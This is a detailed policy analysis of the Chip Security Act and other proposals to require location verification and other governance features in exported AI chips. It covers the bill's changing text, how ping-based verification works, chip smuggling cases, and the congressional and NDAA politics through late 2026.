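# Political feasibility of mandating governance features in AI chips

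## What would a mandate require, and who would have to agree to it?

AI chips are high-performance processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The most important for policy are data-center graphics processors (GPUs), above all Nvidia's. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. Since 2023 US lawmakers and policy researchers have also proposed requiring the chips to have built-in features that help enforce the restrictions, known here as governance features. These can be in the chip itself, in its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) or in supporting software. A mandate is a legal duty to include or operate such a feature, as opposed to a product option that a customer may decline.

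The main proposal is location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its export authorization says it should be. It is the core of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 and still pending in mid-November 2026.

### Licenses, and what happens after the sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, and a company must apply for a license to send a listed item to a restricted destination or customer. Depending on the review policy for that item, officials either apply a presumption of denial, in which case the applicant should expect a refusal, or weigh the sale case by case.

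The Bureau of Industry and Security can change its export licensing policies with immediate effect. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect the day it was published in January, moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from US customers, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received, and that an independent US laboratory will test the chips before they leave. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial.

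BIS confirmed in June 2026 that its license requirement for advanced chips covers companies headquartered in China, Macau and other restricted countries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). So a chip can be in an approved country but held by a company the requirement covers, and no location check will reveal that.

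Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a user or country its authorization does not allow. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. The estimate is uncertain. The more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed give a minimum, but researchers have to model the undetected smuggling without knowing whether it is half of the total or nine-tenths.

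The way AI chips are made and sold helps smugglers. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American law enforcement has little chance to spot or stop a diverted shipment. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Under current law, Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does only if they had "knowledge" of the plan (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). They must ask questions when they see red flags, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, but prosecuting one requires an indictment and extradition, and following the paper trail abroad usually requires a foreign government's help.

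BIS sends inspectors and also draws on trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures. But it is a small agency with old technology, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that even the $450 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027 would not be enough. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China and of setting out non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing machines. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

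Cases like this one explain the interest in checking the chip itself. A dummy server can carry a convincing serial number, but it cannot produce a reply signed with a working chip's own cryptographic key.

### From inspection to kill switch

Proposals differ in how much they would change the hardware, and the mildest require no changes. In an inspection, someone visits the data center, counts the chips and compares their serial numbers with the export records. In an attestation, the company certifies that it can still account for all the chips. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), replacement text for the bill dated July 2025, lists both as alternatives to a technical check.

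Ping-based location verification comes next. Servers at known places time how long a chip takes to answer a signal, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This requires more of the chip than on-site inspection does, but it is less intrusive for the data center. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as "invasive" and ping-based checks as "not invasive", since nobody has to enter the premises. The usual ordering from mild to severe reflects the burden on chipmakers, and a data center operator might well reverse the first two steps.

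Tamper detection creates a record or sounds an alarm when someone opens the hardware or alters its security functions. Usage reporting goes further by transmitting information about how a chip is running and where it is. Voluntary versions already exist. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that it could also indicate which country the chips are in. With such a tool in place, much of the political question is who receives the data and whether the customer may refuse.

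Geofencing limits a chip's capability by letting it work fully only inside set boundaries. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a design in which the chip determines its own location and restricts its operation in places under export controls.

The most extreme feature a mandate could require is a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. The Chip Security Act does not call for one. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group describes this as an explicit prohibition, but the clause only establishes that the bill doesn't require such features and leaves them legal.

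### A ping, worked through

A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known location, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip holds, and the server records the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives 10 ms after the server sends the challenge, the signal traveled at most about 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

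Suppose the license names a data center in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in the same city. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 25 ms to reply over fiber. A reply in 10 ms would therefore show that the chip is not in Shenzhen.

The measurement gives only the chip's maximum distance from the server. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a 40 ms response could come from another country or from a congested network nearby. Measurements from several servers narrow the location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance from each one. Showing which side of a border a chip is on is harder. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would need a response in under 2 ms to rule out a site across the border.

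An operator can add delay to make the location estimate less precise, though this cannot make a distant chip look near. More seriously, a smuggler can lease a line that is straighter and faster than public internet routes, which makes estimates that assume ordinary routes wrong. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary who takes over a landmark server can falsify the timings directly. The method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot locate chips during shipping or warehousing.

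Ping-based verification compares well with the alternatives. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assessed five groups of methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found only ping-based verification and physical inspection workable. Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which is trivial next to chipmakers' profits. Those figures cover only the technical core. CSET, looking at a complete system with inspectors to follow up leads, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

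### Three tests of feasibility

Technical promise does not settle political feasibility, which comes down to three separate tests.

For a mandate to be adopted, either Congress must pass a law or the Commerce Department must issue a rule under its existing powers. How far those powers extend is a separate question.

Even a law that passed easily could go unimplemented unless someone writes the firmware, runs the servers, records where each chip belongs and investigates anomalies. CSET recommends that a single entity be responsible for each chip's intended location even as the chip changes hands, and that a BIS-certified third party run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the inspection work to accredited private auditors, but the United States has no accreditation system for them yet.

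A mandate would have to survive lawsuits, lobbying and a change of government. The AI Diffusion Rule shows how a change of government can undo a rule. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last days, to set up a worldwide licensing framework for advanced chips. In May 2025, under President Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

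A proposal can also do better on one test by doing worse on another. Looser requirements and longer deadlines may win votes but leave BIS able to detect very little. A strict technical standard may work well but give its opponents more reason to fight it in court or wait for a friendlier administration.

### Who can help or block

No single actor controls all three tests.

| Actor | Power over a mandate |
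|---|---|
| Congress | Can create a duty by statute, which a later administration cannot simply withdraw |
| Committee chairs and party leaders | Decide which bills get a vote, and when |
| Commerce Department, through BIS | Writes the detailed rules, sets license conditions and enforces them, or moves slowly |
| White House | Directs Commerce; the President signs or vetoes bills |
| Chipmakers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Control the designs and firmware, and know best what is feasible |
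| Server makers and resellers | Hold the sales records that show where chips went |
| Hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers) | Buy chips in bulk and would have to operate many of the checks |
| Think tanks and advocacy groups | Supply bill language, cost estimates and technical arguments, but have no veto |
| Foreign governments and buyers | Can refuse inspectors or buy other chips |
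| Courts | Can suspend or strike down a rule |

Many of these parties are already working on the Chip Security Act. The legislative tracker Legis1 lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google, Dell, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the US Chamber of Commerce among the organizations engaged on it, along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and 31 lobbying firms. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office posted in July, describes significant opposition in the tech industry to this bill and two related ones on chips and chipmaking equipment. Legis1 therefore seems wrong to treat the length of its list as a sign that the bill has not provoked serious corporate opposition.

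### How a bill becomes law, alone or inside the defense bill

After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee responsible for its subject. For the Chip Security Act, that is Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. The committee debates and amends the text in a session called a markup, then votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. Committee approval doesn't guarantee a floor vote, because party leaders choose which bills reach the floor. The House can pass a bill by simple majority, but in the Senate, if even one senator objects, ending debate typically takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must approve identical text before the President can sign it.

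Most bills fail somewhere in this process, so sponsors look for a larger bill that is sure to pass. Their favorite is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with an NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and Congress enacted another for fiscal 2026. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main source of BIS's authority, passed as part of an NDAA.

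The defense bill has its own procedural hurdles. The 2024 edition of the primer explains that a House Armed Services Committee member who offers an amendment on another committee's subject typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. On the House floor, a special rule determines which amendments members may offer. Senators often combine agreed provisions into one package, called the manager's amendment. Negotiators drawn mainly from the two Armed Services committees then agree on a common text, and if they produce a formal conference report, neither chamber can amend it. A provision can therefore pass one chamber and be dropped during the final negotiations without a separate vote on it.

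Negotiations between the House and Senate can end quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the House passed its version of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill in September 2025, and the Senate passed its own in October. The negotiated text is dated December 8. The House approved it 312–112 on December 10, the Senate approved it 77–20 on December 17, and the President signed it the next day.

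The fiscal 2027 defense bill has moved less smoothly. In July 2026 the manager's amendment in the Senate was set to include the Chip Security Act, but Democrats voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. In a critical blog post on November 18, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) wrote that the chip bill was still under negotiation and that the final defense text was due in December.

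## What does the Chip Security Act require, and how has its text changed?

Every version of the Chip Security Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to write a rule that binds companies. The versions differ mainly in how much discretion they give the Secretary. The May 2025 bills called for location verification on every exported advanced chip within 180 days. A June 2026 amendment would have Commerce study the options first, then require some reliable way of telling whether chips have gone illegally to China or another country of concern. Periodic inspections could meet that requirement.

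| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 amendment | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips and computers containing them, by export control code | Much the same codes, but only products marketed for AI data centers | More codes, but only data center products; central processors and network switches are out |
| Main requirement | Location verification on the product before export | A mechanism that permits location verification, before export | A mechanism that shows whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
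| Who bears the duty | Unnamed; in practice the chip designer | Unnamed; contract manufacturers exempt | For the rule to settle; contract manufacturers exempt |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | Report at 210 days, proposed rule at 270, final rule at one year |
| Accepted methods | No list | Audits, company certifications, pings, other geolocation | Audits, company attestations, pings, or anything else Commerce finds convincing |
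| Reporting diversion | Compulsory for license holders | Compulsory for license holders | Only if Commerce puts it in the final rule |
| Further mechanisms | Study within a year, then a requirement if Commerce finds any appropriate | Narrower study, then a requirement | Repeated studies; Commerce may require the results |

### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. The House Select Committee on China published the text of the House bill, which has the same main clause. Under that clause, a covered product would have to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before it goes to any foreign country, including allies and destinations for which an exporter needs no license today. The clause defines covered products by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes on the BIS control list.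 These include 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and a few related codes.

The clause applies to the product and does not name a company, but in practice chip designers such as Nvidia would have done most of the work because they control the firmware. Commerce could have required only techniques that were feasible on the day the Act became law. Since nobody can redesign a chip in 180 days, the first requirement would almost certainly have been a software or firmware update. It would not have covered chips already abroad unless someone moved or transferred them again.

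The bill also required anyone holding an export license or other authorization to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. This duty was weaker than it looks because the bill did not require anyone to seek out such information, so an exporter who never asked questions might never obtain any.

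A later, more ambitious part of the bill would require Commerce, together with the Defense Department, to study additional mechanisms within a year. These included workload verification, which means checking what kind of computation a chip is running, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary judged any of these appropriate, the Secretary would have to require them on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. Senator Tom Cotton's office described the plan in the same two steps, with location verification in six months and further requirements over the following few years.

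In return, the bill offered exporters an annual Commerce report on whether chips with approved mechanisms could be exported to more countries or on easier terms. The June 2026 amendment kept this provision, which has only ever required Commerce to make recommendations.

### From "outfitted with" to "secured by"

The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* of July 2025 extended the main deadline to one year. It also replaced "outfitted with", which covers only features in or on the product, with "secured by", which also covers outside measures such as visits by an auditor.

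The same draft introduced the list of accepted methods for establishing a chip's location. Someone could audit or inventory the chips at their approved destination, a US-headquartered company could certify that it still had them all, or a landmark server could ping them. Commerce could also approve any other method that established location with significant confidence.

A company certifying its own chips must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of them, so company certification is less of a loophole than it first appears. A US cloud company running its own data center abroad could meet this condition, but a distributor that resells the chips could not. The June 2026 version tightens the rule by requiring the company to control repair and disposal too, but loosens it by letting Commerce accept attestations from any entity it considers reliable. The continuous-control condition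 still mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign operator would have to prove.

Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor, put most of the July draft into *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an amendment dated August 29 that he prepared for that year's defense bill. The text was visibly unfinished and still contained a drafter's bracketed question about what record exporters would have to keep. It gave Commerce two years to complete its study of further mechanisms but required a report on the results after one. It also required a mechanism to secure each chip before export, which is hard to reconcile with an audit at the destination.

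The summer drafts also let Commerce respond to foreign competition by extending US controls to foreign-made chips through a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. If that did not solve the problem, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

### What the kill switch clause gave up

The July draft was also the first to state that the Act should not be read as mandating kill switches or geofencing. The clause covers any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip and any that would undermine its cybersecurity. It addresses a concern raised by critics such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which warned that mandatory location verification could create new vulnerabilities.

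A deletion in the same draft probably matters more than the clause. Under the May 2025 bills, Commerce would have had to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and then require any it found appropriate. That phrase fairly describes a kill switch, though the bills did not order one. The drafters removed this item from the study, along with workload verification, and neither returned in the August 2025 or June 2026 amendments.

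Supporters therefore gave up a route by which the Act itself could have stopped a smuggled chip from working. The later versions focus on detection. If a smuggled chip is found in Shenzhen, it keeps running, but the US government can prosecute anyone involved who is within its reach and refuse the next license.

The clause does not ban such features, though, and the June 2026 text arguably leaves Commerce some room to require them. Commerce's later studies may cover "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, and the Secretary may then require the resulting methods. Another provision preserves Commerce's enforcement powers under existing export control law. A chipmaker would argue that Congress named kill switches because it didn't want them, and a court might well agree, though the text does not settle the point.

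Two edits to the bill between August 2025 and June 2026 make it easier to defend a requirement for ping-based location verification. Under the August amendment, Commerce did not have to require a "hardware-based" location mechanism. Ping-based verification depends on a secret key that is usually held in hardware, so opponents could have argued that the exclusion covered it. The June amendment excludes only mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware, so Commerce can use security functions the chip already has. The protection for cybersecurity now applies to mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it, whereas the earlier wording might have left almost any added code open to challenge.

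### Assessment before requirement

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further rewrite in March 2026. As Rehman quotes it, the main clause now requires, as far as practicable, a dependable way to tell whether a chip has gone illegally to one of the "destinations of concern". It no longer requires a way to tell where the chip is. Commerce would choose among the listed methods, which included audits.

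Supporters' descriptions of the bill did not keep up with changes to its text. Just before the committee vote, FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, wrote in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill would require chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) described a looser requirement, with mechanisms "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers".

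Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move the evidence before inspectors arrived. This is a real weakness, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment. Commerce could fix it by requiring unannounced visits in the rule, since periodic audits can be unannounced.

It is less clear who asked for which change. Huizenga credited the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman blames the chip industry's main trade association for the longer deadlines, but presents this as an assumption.

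Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, adds an assessment before the requirement. Commerce must begin the assessment on the day of enactment and consult other departments, industry and outside experts. It must then recommend a set of mechanisms that is effective at detecting smuggling, feasible, cost-effective and good for US technology leadership. If the President signed the measure in late December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposed rule in September and the final rule in December.

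The deadline for a binding requirement is still one year, but the strength of the requirement now depends on Commerce's report. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" Commerce has submitted. The March wording would have let Congress hold a reluctant Secretary to an outside standard. Under the June wording, the Secretary sets the standard and could weaken the rule by submitting weak recommendations.

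The rule may also vary "by geographical region and by party". Commerce could ask a US cloud company in Japan for an annual attestation while requiring pings and audits from a little-known reseller in Southeast Asia. This makes sense if the aim is to focus effort where smuggling is likely, but it also gives every large buyer a reason to lobby for the lighter treatment.

"Destinations of concern" are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, plus any others that Commerce adds. This definition narrows what a mechanism has to detect. It would not have to detect a chip that moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, or one that stayed in Malaysia in the hands of an unauthorized Chinese-owned company. The May 2025 duty to report diversion would have covered both cases if the exporter learned of them.

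The narrower question suits ping-based verification, which can rule out a distant country more easily than it can confirm an address. Some changes in the June text that seem to weaken the bill therefore bring the legal test closer to what the technology can measure.

Commerce can now choose whether to require reporting, but the requirement it may adopt has a better trigger. Companies would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A chip that stopped responding could therefore trigger a report without anyone first having to obtain credible information.

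Other parts of the June text are stronger than the 2025 drafts. Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips, whereas the August amendment covered only license holders. Any violation would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act and carry that law's penalties. The August amendment exempted chips not "marketed" for AI data centers, which a seller might have exploited by relabeling chips. The June text exempts only chips neither designed nor marketed for that use.

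The waiver is also harder to use than its opening words suggest. Commerce must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that existing export control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Commerce makes these findings itself, but it must send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

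The Senate version could differ. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a July 2026 news item, reported that the Act was in the Senate's package of defense bill amendments but described none of its provisions. American Compass's summary of a letter urging negotiators to keep the Act said only that the package "reportedly" contained it. The Act was still a candidate for the final defense bill on December 3, when Senate Banking chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

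### A chip feature, or a duty to know where chips are?

Suppose a Malaysian data center orders 1,000 Nvidia GPUs. Under the May 2025 bills, each GPU would need working location verification before export. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce might require this too, or it might let an auditor visit once a year to count the GPUs. If it chose audits, the GPUs would be identical to those Nvidia sells today.

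The May 2025 bills contained a mandate, in the sense of a legal duty to include or operate a governance feature. The June 2026 amendment by itself does not. It requires Commerce to ensure that someone can tell whether exported chips have ended up in China, but lets Commerce decide whether the chip plays any part in this. As the original bill did, the amendment allows Commerce to keep a register of each chip's location and current user, but it doesn't require one. Without a register, a check can show that a chip is outside China but not whether it is at the location given in its license.

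The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning when it reviewed the March 2026 text. It did not count the security mechanisms as a mandate on business under the law on unfunded mandates, because exporters have no presumptive right to a license and so new license conditions take nothing from them. The only private-sector mandate it found was the requirement that companies without licenses provide information on request, at a cost below the $214 million threshold. This is a technical test in budget law, and a chipmaker that had to write and maintain new firmware would still see that as an obligation.

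Commerce could still turn the June text into a feature mandate. The assessment must favor methods that are effective and cheap, and CSET's simulations suggest using pings for the riskier destinations. Within a year, the Secretary would have a legal basis for requiring pings, but could instead meet the same deadline with audits and attestations.

Cost may favor the lighter option. The Congressional Budget Office expected that under the March text, Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, to write regulations, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Those tasks don't include running landmark servers or inspecting data centers, so companies would have to pay for that work or Congress would have to provide more money.

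## Who in Congress supports a mandate, and why has none become law?

Members of Congress rarely oppose the Chip Security Act in public, and nobody voted against it when a House committee voted on it in March 2026. It still has not become law almost nineteen months after its introduction. It was delayed mostly because committee chairs and party leaders did not schedule it, the administration avoided taking a position, and unrelated disputes held up the defense bill that was supposed to include it. By December 4, 2026, several of these obstacles seemed to be easing.

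### Sponsors in both parties

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate bill, *S. 1705* (2025), on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later. He and his seven original cosponsors were split evenly between the parties. The U.S. Congress record lists the cosponsors as Republicans John Moolenaar, Rick Crawford and Darin LaHood and Democrats Bill Foster, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer.

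The sponsors' committee seats mattered as much as their party balance. Huizenga chairs a subcommittee of House Foreign Affairs, which has jurisdiction over export controls. Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, but the Senate referred his bill to the Banking Committee, where he has no seat. Huizenga could therefore advocate for the House bill within the committee considering it, while Cotton had to rely on Banking's members to take up the Senate bill.

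By early September 2026, the House bill had 36 cosponsors, 22 Republicans and 14 Democrats, in the U.S. Congress listing. Most of them (23) signed on between July and December 2025, while Congress was working on that year's defense bill. Only one, Republican Don Bacon, joined after the committee vote. In the Senate, PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists at least nine cosponsors:

- Republicans Cynthia Lummis, Jim Banks, Pete Ricketts, David McCormick and Josh Hawley
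- Democrats Maggie Hassan, Brian Schatz, Christopher Coons and Elizabeth Warren

The Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, the page for its December 2026 hearing, lists five of the nine (Lummis, Banks, Ricketts, McCormick and Warren) as committee members. So the bill had supporters on the committee, including the senior Democrat, but it lacked the chair's support for most of its time in Congress.

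Cosponsor numbers are a poor predictor of a floor vote. Huizenga and the 36 cosponsors make up less than 9% of the House, yet more members voted for the bill in one committee than had sponsored it in the whole House. Most members don't sign bills outside their own committees, so not cosponsoring is weak evidence of how a member would vote.

### Different reasons for the same vote

The Republicans who lead on the issue focus on China's military. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, chairman Brian Mast argued that advanced chips were already shaping the battlefields in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and would shape decisions about nuclear weapons. Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, added that the bill would carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan by implementing location verification.

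Moolenaar's second argument is politically useful. The bill targets smuggled chips and leaves licensed sales alone, so a Republican can vote for it without opposing the president's decision to let Nvidia sell some chips to China. Cotton and Huizenga relied on this distinction in a March 20, 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in which they presented smuggling as a threat to the administration's export policy and asked him to start applying parts of the bill without waiting for Congress (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

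Warren emphasizes enforcement. When she joined Cotton's bill, she called it a "commonsense fix" that would keep enforcement officials ahead of smugglers (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*). Democrats also have a partisan reason to press the issue. During Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of negotiating away export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). At the same event, Warren said Congress should set the policy by law rather than leave it to talks that included technology executives.

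Republicans therefore present the bill as support for the president's policy, while Democrats present it as a check on the president. The coalition can hold as long as members can back the text without choosing between those descriptions, which is easier with a tracking requirement than with a ban on sales.

Concern about the dangers of AI itself is harder to find in the sponsors' statements. Foster comes closest to making a separate technical argument. In the joint announcement from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, he drew on his background as a physicist, chip designer and AI programmer to argue that suitable tools already exist. AI safety groups back the bill, but even they tend to talk to lawmakers about China. Before a January 2026 vote on a related bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gave Republicans a fact sheet about the president's AI plan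 and China's need for better chips, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Some members of the coalition are probably worried about AI risk, but they have not needed to persuade their colleagues of it to build support.

### Left out of the 2025 defense bill

Huizenga's amendment of August 2025 was the first attempt to put the Chip Security Act into a defense bill. It failed, and Trump signed the fiscal 2026 defense law in December without the act. The Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) lists the three national security priorities that chairman Tim Scott celebrated in the law: a bill to protect military bases, an extension of the Defense Production Act, and the FIGHT China Act on foreign investment.

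The chip security amendment's unfinished text can't have helped its chances, and the politics were also unfavorable. With White House backing, Nvidia successfully lobbied that year to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A finished amendment might well have met the same resistance.

The law shows that Banking Committee legislation, including on China policy, can pass as part of a defense bill when the chair wants it included, but in 2025 Scott, the chair, had other priorities.

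### The committee vote of March 2026

The House committee took up the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, in which individual votes are not recorded. But the U.S. Congress action record lists a recorded vote, "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0". *UNANIMOUS*, from Representative Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count.

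The official record shows that the vote was 42–0. Both reports may be accurate, because committees often take a voice vote first and hold the recorded vote later the same day. Bloomberg published its story at 4:14 p.m. Washington time, possibly before the final count.

The committee's unanimous vote is encouraging but limited evidence of support for a mandate. Members approved a softened text that let the Commerce Department choose audits, and they knew the Senate had yet to act. The vote shows that no member saw enough reason to go on record against tracking smuggled chips. It is weaker evidence of how many would take a political risk for the bill if the president objected.

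Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 to give Congress more control over chip sales to China, and it directly challenges the president's licensing power. Opponents argued that the chips Trump would allow China to buy weren't the most advanced and that selling them kept China dependent on American technology. Although the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House, the same committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026, with one member voting present (Roll Call, 2026). White House opposition therefore probably matters less in committee than at the next stage, when party leaders decide what reaches the floor.

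After March, the House could have taken up the Chip Security Act under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for uncontroversial bills that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The bill was a natural candidate because its committee vote was 42–0, and cost was no obstacle because the Congressional Budget Office found negligible effects on direct spending and revenue. But in early September the tracker still showed no House roll call. House passage alone would have increased pressure on the Senate without getting the bill out of the Banking Committee, which may be why its sponsors went back to the defense bill.

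### What passes easily

The Senate can act quickly on chip smuggling when a bill requires little of chipmakers. On May 20, 2026, it passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act without objection, although a single senator could have stopped it.

NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) describes a reward program modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's. BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports of export violations and open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. A person whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. The bill would guarantee whistleblowers confidentiality and bar employers from retaliating.

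The program would pay for its rewards out of violators' fines, and no company would have to change a chip, write firmware or let an auditor in. A company that opposed the bill would have to explain why its employees shouldn't report crimes. The sponsors, Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, were also well placed, since both sit on the Banking and Intelligence Committees.

| Bill | Main effect | Leading supporters | Progress |
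|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rewards people who report export violations | Senators Rounds (R) and Warner (D); Representatives Kean (R) and Julie Johnson (D) | Passed the Senate without objection; approved by House committee |
| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require a way to detect diverted chips | Senator Cotton (R); Representative Huizenga (R) | Approved by House committee, 42–0; in the planned Senate defense package |
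| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of the strongest chips to China for a period and lets Congress block other licenses | Senator Banks (R); Representative Mast (R) | Approved by House committee, 42–2; in the planned Senate defense package |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China | Senators Ricketts (R) and Schumer (D); Representative Baumgartner (R) | Approved by House committee; in the planned Senate defense package |

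The whistleblower bill and the Chip Security Act both target chip smuggling. The whistleblower bill's reward works only if someone in or near a smuggling scheme knows about it and decides to talk. The Chip Security Act would make companies look for diversion even when nobody comes forward, which makes it more useful against a well-run scheme but also gives companies more to object to.

Even the easier bill had not become law after its Senate vote. The House committee had approved a companion bill on April 22, but in late May Rounds was still trying to get it through the full House.

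### A package in the Senate

Huizenga tried again to pass a mandate through the defense bill with the amendment of June 28, 2026. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, but an unrelated voter eligibility measure complicated it further. According to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), the bill included that measure, the SAVE America Act, and authorized about $1.15 trillion.

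By then the better route was through the Senate. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the manager's amendment. Banks and Warren had led the push, according to the July news item *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*. The package also included the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, whose ban on sales of the strongest chips was cut from two years to 18 months.

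The MATCH Act, or Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), deals with the machines that make chips. It would have the United States work with allied suppliers to keep sensitive chipmaking equipment out of China, and it would extend American controls to foreign firms if their governments didn't act. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to all three measures within days.

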